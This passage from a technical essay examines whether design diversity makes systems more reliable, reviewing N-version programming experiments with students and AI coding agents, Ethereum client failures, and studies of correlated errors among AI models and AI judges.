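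Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, showed that the result still holds when the teams are not fully separate, for instance because a change of deadline affects both. This is the best theoretical reason to think that not knowing the failures favours diversity, since the engineer doesn't need to list any of them. But she learns only that mixing is no worse, not how much better it is.

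The result also assumes that the system works whenever either part does, as in a reactor with two safety systems that can each shut it down. Diversity can do harm when the system needs a majority of its parts to be right, as with three airspeed sensors and a voter. Suppose inputs x, y and z each turn up 1% of the time. Programs made by method A always fail on x and y, those made by method B on y and z, and those made by method C on x and z. Three programs made by method A would fail together on 2% of inputs. One program from each method would produce a wrong majority on all three inputs, or 3% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues point out that such cases exist even when the methods are equally reliable.

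If one method is known to be worse, the engineer has to weigh how much worse it is against how differently it fails. In the worked example, suppose a second method failed on 9% of all inputs, spread evenly. Pairing a program made by method A with one made by this second method would be as good as pairing two made by method A, even though the second method fails about eighty times as often. If it failed more often than that, the engineer should use method A twice.

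Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software for the flight controls of its A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which helps to catch such mistakes. Boeing did use different types of processor. Salako and Strigini argue that teams need not be either completely separate or free to share everything. A correction to the specification may be worth sending to both teams, even if it spreads one team's view of the problem to the other. The teams can avoid this trade-off with test cases. If both use the same method, giving each team its own random set is at least as good on average as having them share one.

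### Different in what respect?

Two programs in different languages may use the same algorithm, and two algorithms may rely on the same wrong formula. Downer bases an objection on this, drawing on work by the sociologist Harry Collins about engineers who tried to copy a type of laser. To build the "same" laser, they had to decide which features mattered, such as the thickness or colour of the wires. Downer argues that engineers who want to build something different face the same problem. They might use wires of another thickness, replace the wires with something else, or avoid electricity altogether. They can vary only a finite list of features, and the parts may share a weakness in any feature not on the list.

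The three makes of engine that failed in volcanic ash, for example, apparently all ran hot enough to melt it. An engineer would have had to know about this danger to vary the running temperature deliberately, and if she had known, she could have dealt with it directly.

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to neural networks. It gives three conditions under which diverse design choices lead to fewer shared failures: the choices should be logically unrelated, the failures typical of each should have different causes, and there should be no reason to think one choice better than another. The second condition raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can check it without knowing something about what causes the failures.

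Differences between parts can help even if nobody chose them well. In the worked example, two teams using the same method differ only by chance, yet their programs fail together one-eleventh as often as identical copies. Whatever the failure rates, if a system works whenever either of two identical parts does, replacing one of them with a different part cannot make the system less reliable, because the system still fails only when the remaining original does.

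Downer accepts that diversity makes systems more reliable, but he objects to using it to prove a particular failure rate, because nobody can measure how different the parts are in the respects that matter. His objection is therefore much stronger against the epistemic argument for redundancy than against the performance argument.

Unlisted failures also somewhat weaken the performance argument, because diversity achieves little where θ is close to 1. A second team will probably handle a situation that one team in ten overlooks, but every team may get it wrong if nobody in the industry has thought of it. If one input in 100,000 is of this kind, the chance that both programs fail rises by about 0.00001, whichever methods the teams used. This makes almost no difference to identical copies, but it makes the best pair about fifty times more likely to fail.

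Diversity is partly a matter of having a second team to catch what the first happened to miss, and this is a weaker reason for it when nobody has conceived of the failure. Even then, a part can survive without anyone having planned for it. The 747's wings kept working in the ash, although their designers had probably not considered ash either, because they worked on a different principle from the engines and nothing in them had to stay clear of melted rock. This suggests that parts that work on different principles are more likely to help against failures nobody has imagined, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

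### What to make different

If an aircraft has two computers that calculate its airspeed, the simplest way to make them diverse is to have separate teams write the code. This protects against a mistake by one programmer, but not against a wrong formula in the specification, which both teams may follow correctly. Bishop reports that the specification was the main source of shared faults in many early experiments. Different code also does not make failures independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written programs failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted about 115. Pairing such programs can still make a system more reliable, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues found in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026).

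The teams could also work from different specifications. One might receive a formula and the other a table of measurements from test flights. A mistake in the formula would then affect only one computer. But if the two specifications are not equivalent, two correct programs could disagree. Bishop therefore expects most projects to use one good specification, unless someone can prove that two are mathematically equivalent.

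Using different architectures makes the computers differ more. One might run a neural network trained on flight data, and the other a short conventional program. They would probably make different kinds of mistake, but if both read the same airspeed tubes, ash in the tubes could still give both a false reading.

To guard against that, engineers can give the computers different inputs, which they call functional diversity. For example, aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer describes how US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with the bearings of landmarks. He warns that different inputs can still be linked. Moisture might damage both a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor, and extremes of pressure and temperature often occur together. Littlewood and colleagues add that different sensors do not protect against similar programming mistakes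 in the computers that read them.

The same distinction applies to groups of AI agents. Agents built on different models may all consult one search index or one set of measurements. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that diverse agents can still fail together if this shared evidence is wrong. An engineer who has different models but only one source of data may gain more from a second source than from another model.

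Different inputs can help even when the programs are identical. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on machines that were not exactly in step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only when a machine was in some unusual state, and the other machine was usually in a different one. In an experiment, Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made a program fail. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The engineer may not know which kind of fault she has, so she may not know whether changing the inputs will be very effective or almost useless.

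### Cybernetics and biology

Some people defend diversity on more general grounds. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to control. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state it as

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

where V(E) is the variety of the environment, V(R) that of the controller, and V(E′) the variety that remains in the outcome. Variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. If there are eight possible disturbances and the controller has two responses, for example, there must be at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes. To ensure a single outcome, the controller needs at least eight responses.

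The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition, so it doesn't establish that a system facing unknown disturbances should have as many different responses as possible. A controller with a thousand responses may have none that works. The engineer also can't count disturbances that nobody has thought of, and Wang and colleagues note that a system with many possible responses has to use some of its capacity to choose between them.

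The law also assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. This is often false. Spare fuel, for instance, helps an aircraft in many kinds of emergency. Where one precaution works against many disturbances, a system may need much less variety than the law implies. Diverse programs also may not add variety in Ashby's sense, because two programs that calculate the same airspeed in different ways produce the same response.

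Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for parts that differ in structure and overlap only partly in what they do. Imagine two teams of four workers, where each worker can do one job a day. In the first team, two workers can cook or clean and the other two can drive or do repairs. In the second team, one can cook or clean, one can clean or drive, one can drive or do repairs, and one can do repairs or cook. Both teams can do one of each job. If one day there are two cooking jobs, one cleaning job and one driving job, the first team fails because it has only two people for the three cooking and cleaning jobs. The second team can do all four jobs by reassigning people, even if nobody planned for such a day.

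In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) simulated a similar arrangement with proteins, each of which could contribute to at most two traits of an organism. In one version of the model, the proteins came in groups that could affect exactly the same traits, and in the other, the traits they could affect overlapped only partly. The simulation disabled genes, let the remaining proteins shift between tasks, and counted how many new kinds of organism further mutations could reach. The paper calls this access to new forms evolvability, and it tended to be orders of magnitude greater in the systems with partial overlap.

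This is some evidence that partial overlap makes a system more adaptable, but not that it makes the system fail less often. A mutation that produces something new may be useful to a species over thousands of generations, but a new behaviour in a flight-control computer is usually unwelcome. The model is also very simple. Every contribution to a trait has the same size, and proteins move to where they are needed without a central manager that could fail. Engineers would have to build that ability to reassign tasks, and it might itself contain a common fault.

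Lehman and colleagues make a related argument from evolution. They distinguish two ways of dealing with an unknown future. In "anticipate-and-train", which they consider typical of machine learning, developers collect the problems they expect and train one system to solve them. In "diversify-and-filter", many different designs face whatever happens, and those that fail disappear. Each species is like a bet on a way to survive, and the coelacanth, a fish that has lasted for 400 million years, has been a successful one. Evolution can also produce animals that do well in places their ancestors never encountered, such as the zebra mussels that reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s.

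These examples are weaker evidence that any one design is robust. People notice the species that thrive in a new place but not those that died in the ballast tank. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and life has continued because there were so many others, but an aircraft in an ash cloud has only the engines it took off with. Developers can imitate evolution more safely by trying out many designs in simulations or low-risk uses and discarding those that fail. However, this removes only designs that fail during the trial, so all the remaining designs could still be vulnerable to something that has not happened yet.

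## Do separately written programs fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but only experiments can show how much more often. Most of these experiments test N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version then runs on every input, and a voter accepts the majority answer.

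Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed the method in 1978. Supporters hoped that voting would make up for weaknesses in the individual versions, so that developers could spend less on testing them. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Voting could make up for those weaknesses only if the versions rarely failed on the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

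In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, treated as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted program.

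The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127 as the number expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once. Students from both universities wrote versions with the shared faults, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

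More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, which failed this way only when the first did too. Other mistakes were individual slips, which two correct versions can outvote. One student typed "i" instead of "j", which caused 1,297 failures.

Voting would have greatly reduced failures despite the shared mistakes. The average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. The published counts of joint failures imply that the average group of three would fail on about 37, which is 19 times better. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

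### Was the experiment fair?

Avižienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. They objected that the programmers were students working without a common method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a newer experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six versions before acceptance.

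Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that the Los Angeles group had counted identical faults, but joint failures defeat a voter, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the newer experiment's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ, while their own specification described only what the program had to do. Knight and Leveson's versions also failed far less often than those in an earlier Los Angeles experiment, where the average failure rate was 27%, although that experiment may have used harder test cases.

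Their strongest reply was that a NASA project had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs and a different problem. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in that project. They also stressed the limits of their claim, which was that the failures were not independent for this particular problem and that engineers should therefore not rely on calculations that assume independence. They had not called the method useless.

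Bishop raises a different doubt, about the choice of problem. Most of the launch conditions are met if any group of points passes some test, so a mistake about one group makes no difference if another group passes. Suppose two programs each make such a mistake on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, but a mistake affects the output only on the 10% of inputs where no other group passes. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs and both fail on 0.001%, which is ten times the rate expected if the failures were independent. Bishop estimates that this effect could increase joint failures in the launch problem by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

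The excess Knight and Leveson found was about tenfold, so shared misunderstandings may explain less of it than they seem to. But this doesn't help the user, since the programs still fail together whatever the reason. The NASA problem also left little room for such masking, and voting among three versions there reduced the average failure rate only fourfold.

The best evidence that separately written programs rarely fail together comes from Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for a problem NASA had used earlier, calculating an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might be broken. The Hong Kong teams had a corrected specification, whereas NASA's teams had worked from the first version, which contained errors. Only four of the Hong Kong programs failed in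 100,000 tests, and there were 57 joint failures. The NASA programs had more than 21,000 joint failures in about 920,000 tests.

If those four programs had failed independently at the same rates, about 63 joint failures would be expected, which is close to the actual total. Individual pairs differed more from chance. One pair failed together 25 times, when about eight were expected, and another never did, when 17 were expected. The average group of three programs, deciding by majority vote, would have failed about 460 times less often than the average program. Cai and colleagues give a much larger figure, but they count each joint failure in only one of the 32 groups it affects.

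A better specification probably explains part of the difference from NASA's results, but better teaching may also have contributed. The Hong Kong students had the benefit of 17 more years of progress in how programming is taught, and they knew, for example, to guard against dividing by zero.

### The same experiment with AI

AI coding agents can write dozens of versions of a program for less than it costs to recruit 27 programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with their original specification. Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus had 23 AI models each attempt the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 versions. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 attempts either never produced the required program or crashed immediately.

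| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures that independence predicts | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per majority-voted triple | about 37 | 131 |

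The agents' programs were better individually, but groups of three did worse because most of the failing programs had made the same mistake. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments drew their random inputs differently.

The mistake was in the condition about circles. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, this circle is much bigger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

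This fault caused failures on 419 inputs. The published figures fit the assumption that 18 of the 48 programs have it. A group of three chosen at random then has a 31% chance of containing at least two of the 18, in which case the majority output is wrong on all 419 inputs. The average number of failures per group should be about 31% of 419, or 131, which matches the observed average. The worst groups also fail on exactly 419 inputs.

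So voting did little about the shared fault. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 mostly because any two better programs could outvote one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average version would have failed on 173 inputs and the average group of three on about 136.

Using different languages did not help with the circles either. The same 419 inputs caused joint failures among the Pascal programs, among the Python programs and among the Rust programs. However, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input, so anyone who had known this beforehand could have used just one of them, without the vote.

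Ron and his co-authors attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since the specification clearly defines it as whether a circle of the given radius can contain the points. Another condition is ambiguous because programmers can measure an angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires programmers to compare numbers to only six significant digits, and after this rounding the two methods sometimes give different answers. A program can therefore follow the specification and still be counted as failing because the trusted program measured the angle the other way.

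### Measuring how much of the gain voting achieves

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models solve 224 programming-contest problems, rather than just one, in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the results of voting with those expected if failures were independent.

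They call a program or a voting group correct if it passes every test for a problem. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

(R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here R_single is the share of individual programs that are correct, R_vote is the share of voting groups that are correct, and R_independent is the share of voting groups that would be correct if failures were independent. A value of 1 means voting achieved all the improvement that independence would allow, and 0 means it achieved none.

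To find R_independent, they start from how many tests each program fails. Suppose there are ten tests and each of three programs fails one of them. On any one test, each program has a 0.9 chance of passing, so if they fail independently, the chance that at least two pass is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The chance that the majority passes all ten tests is 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. Suppose there are 100 such groups. Each program fails a test, so none is correct and R_single is 0. If the programs failed independently, voting should produce a correct result in about 75 groups. If it does so in only 33, because at least two programs fail the same test in each of the other 67, redundancy effectiveness is 33/75, or 0.44.

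Nogueira and colleagues found something similar. Voting raised the share of correct results from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. Redundancy effectiveness hardly changed, from 0.43 with three programs to 0.44 with five. When one model wrote every program, effectiveness was only 0.27 with three and 0.24 with five. Varying the prompts made little difference.

The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from a few tests that every programmer finds difficult rather than from a similarity peculiar to AI. But inspection of about 650 faulty programs showed that programs could fail on different tests for the same underlying reason, which makes them look more diverse than they are. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had ignored the grid's layout and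 used only overall quantities such as its size.

No combination of models was correct more often than the best single model, which got 98% right. The study did not include the strongest models available, and contest problems are much smaller than most real software. Still, it suggests that a developer should compare a voting group with the best single program she could get, not just the average one.

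### Separately written programs in use

The Ethereum blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, provides evidence from programs that people rely on. Several teams have written separate versions of its software, called clients, from common specifications. Each computer usually runs one client to process transactions and another to agree with other computers on the record. Validators, participants across the network who have put down deposits, vote on blocks of transactions. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits support it.

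On 4 December 2025, nearly all the computers running one client, Prysm, became overloaded. To check votes that referred to an older part of the record, they repeatedly recalculated its earlier states. Some tried to do the same calculation more than 700 times at once. According to *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer, Offchain Labs, participation fell to 75% and the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks. But blocks still became final, and users noticed little.

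The outcome depended on Prysm's share of the network. If more than a third of validators had used it, the network would temporarily have stopped finalizing blocks. A client used by more than two-thirds of validators can finalize invalid blocks if a fault makes it accept them. Another client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56% of the network after the incident, so containing the Prysm fault seems to have left Ethereum less protected against later faults.

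An earlier incident shows that two clients can have similar weaknesses. In May 2023, old votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Participation fell to 40% one day and 31% the next, and blocks temporarily stopped becoming final on both days. Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the old votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this was the better choice on those days, but adds that it could have caused trouble if the network had split, which Prysm's more careful checking was meant to handle.

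Voting can also make matters worse. On 24 February 2025, Ethereum's developers tried out an upgrade on Holesky, a test network. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block because they had the wrong address for the contract that takes validators' deposits. This address differs between Ethereum networks, and three of the five teams had not set the right one for Holesky, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*.

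The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025). But more than two-thirds of the network was running the three faulty ones, so the validators voted for the wrong version of the record. Even with one vote per client, the invalid block would have won three to two. Lighthouse, which relied on the validators' votes when catching up with the network, then got stuck on the wrong version too. Its developers had to add an option to ignore the invalid block.

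Separate clients also help find faults before they cause harm. Three days after the Holesky failure, someone reported inputs on which Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a cryptographic calculation. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, traces the difference to Geth, which passed only one of three test cases while Nethermind passed them all. Bishop reports that in one experiment with reactor software, comparing versions revealed 31 of 33 known faults. One of the two it missed was a calculation error small enough to fall within the permitted tolerance. The method also misses faults that the test inputs never trigger and faults that lead all the versions to the same wrong answer.

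### Mistakes in the specification

Nine days after the Holesky failure, the same upgrade went wrong on another test network, Sepolia, even though the clients followed their specification. It required them to read every message from the deposit contract as a deposit, and to report an error if the message had the wrong form. On Sepolia, only people with a special token could make deposits, so the contract also sent a message each time a token moved. Van der Wijden (2025) explains in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* that the clients expected 576 bytes of data and received 32. Any block that contained a deposit was therefore invalid, and the network began producing empty blocks.

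Van der Wijden, who works on Geth, writes that all the clients followed this rule, whereas Beiko (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*, says the problem affected "many" of them. Beiko adds that it could not have happened on the main Ethereum network. The developers first removed the deposits causing the errors, believing that only trusted people could make more. But the rules for tokens allow anyone to transfer zero tokens, and someone used this to trigger the fault again. Normal service returned about six and a half hours after the upgrade, once every team had released a corrected client.

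A vote among the clients could not have prevented this, because voting compares the programs' outputs with one another, not with what users need. Writing programs separately protects against mistakes that most teams don't make, such as a mistyped letter or a calculation that overloads one client. It gives less protection when the problem leads many programmers to the same mistake, as with the circles. It gives almost none when the specification is wrong, and following that specification more carefully makes the programs more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

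Ordinary testing may not catch these mistakes either, since testers often use the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, the developers had removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of these 12.

Separately written programs can also fail together when their shared specification omits a failure. If the specification for an airspeed program does not mention that ash can block the pitot tubes, 27 teams may write 27 programs that all accept readings from blocked tubes. A few teams might add a check that the specification doesn't require, but the majority of programs would outvote theirs.

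One remedy is to have two people write the specification independently. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which C. V. Ramamoorthy and his co-workers had two specifications written this way in a formal language, then checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote a program. This check can reveal something that one writer forgot or that the two understood differently. But if two people had specified Sepolia's rules and neither had thought about token messages, both specifications would have had the same gap.

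## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake because they follow the same specification. AI models that answer questions may also repeat the same misconceptions, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Someone who asks models from three companies to check an answer needs to know how often all three will be wrong.

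### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 four-option questions for the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

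Models from different companies are not necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, however, so some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A mistake in the answer key can also make models appear to share an error, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

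This measure also ignores how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared that rate with the rate expected if errors were independent. It tested two simple classifiers rather than language models. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of similar past cases. Both rated the severity of events in 82,332 records of network traffic. One was wrong on 19.3% of records and the other on 19.7%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8%. Both were actually wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times as many.

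On hospital records, the same ratio was only 1.30, but its maximum possible value was also lower. Two classifiers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the higher error rate. That limit is about 5 for the network data but less than 2 for the hospital data, where the random forest alone was wrong 51% of the time. The correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent errors, was 0.61 for the network data and 0.28 for the hospital data. The network classifiers did share more of their errors, but the two ratios make the difference look larger than it is.

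### Why accurate models agree anyway

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. If the two models are in fact both wrong on 5.5% of questions, then both are right on 85.5% and their results match on 91%. This gives κ = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

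*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Suppose each question has four options and the models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. They then agree on 88.8% of all questions, where independent models would agree on 81.3%, and κ falls to 0.4. The refined measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, because two models can be almost the same even when their top choices differ. For example, one might give 51% to A and 49% to B, while the other gives 49% to A and 51% to B.

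Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

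A less worrying explanation is that better models make fewer real mistakes, so faulty answer keys account for more of their remaining errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, audited its answer key and found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers in the key. Removing those questions changed the average shared error by only about 5%, but faulty keys could matter more for the best models.

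Shared mistakes can distort the results when one model marks another's work. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

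Shared mistakes can also matter when nobody combines the models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, but if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the others were more likely to reject that applicant too.

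### How many votes is a panel worth?

Suppose n models estimate a number, their errors all have the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single model. For m independent models it would be 1/m times. Setting these equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models with r = 0.6 therefore give about as much information as 1.6 independent models. Adding more models with the same r cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 1.7.

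*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them were equivalent to only 1.1. Using different models was only slightly better than asking one model repeatedly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable here, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

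The formula describes variance and does not give the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and any two are both wrong on 10, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.375. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | All three share the same 10 errors | Each pair shares a different 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of voters | 1.7 | 1.7 |
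| Questions that all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Questions that the majority gets wrong | 10 | 30 |

Voting halves the number of errors in one case and increases it by 50% in the other. An engineer who knew only the error rates and the correlation could not predict which would happen.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured both quantities. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models had similar error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if they voted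 independently. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people chose, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore reflect differences in how people and models read a sentence.

If all the models' answers are wrong, no method of choosing among them can succeed. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. As in the table, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail at once. But 17 problems is a small number, and a marking mistake would also look like a failure by every model. Chen had already replaced one marking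 program because it misjudged wordy answers.

A panel with few effective voters can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judge configurations for labelling shopping data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters, but it outperformed every individual judge. In the Colombian law test, however, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

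### Which differences matter?

Several of these studies compare models from the same family (usually the same developer) with models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) does this with 15 models and a set of true and false claims, using readings of the models' internal activity. The table also includes figures from Chen and *SynthAVE*.

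| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen's mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen's harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Labels for shopping data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Using models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors in all four rows, but the correlation stays well above zero. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

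Gorbett and colleagues also show why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors, r, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one model with one that accepts only 15% of false claims, with r still at 0.36, lowers the rate to 8.1%. A slightly more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors as much as one from another family. In the actual tests, taking the second model from another family reduced the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

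Models from the same company usually have similar training data, fine-tuning and design, so comparing companies cannot show which of these matters. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an experiment with pairs of AI agents that varied the model and the company separately. Pairs with different models failed together less often than pairs with the same model, but using models from different companies had no clear further effect.

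Older work on classifiers suggests that training data affects how much models' mistakes overlap. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models trained in increasingly different ways, from the same method with a new random starting point to entirely different datasets. The models' errors overlapped less as their training differed more.

Changing a model's method without changing its data may help or do harm. McDonnell and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing a boundary between them. The change had opposite effects on the network and hospital data, which an engineer could not have predicted from the names of the methods. On the network data, the correlation between the classifier's errors and the random forest's fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the combined system underrated fewer threats. On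 the hospital data, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and the system underrated more of the urgent cases.

Fine-tuning seems to make language models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions than among models without this tuning. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar sets of instructions.

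### Changing the architecture

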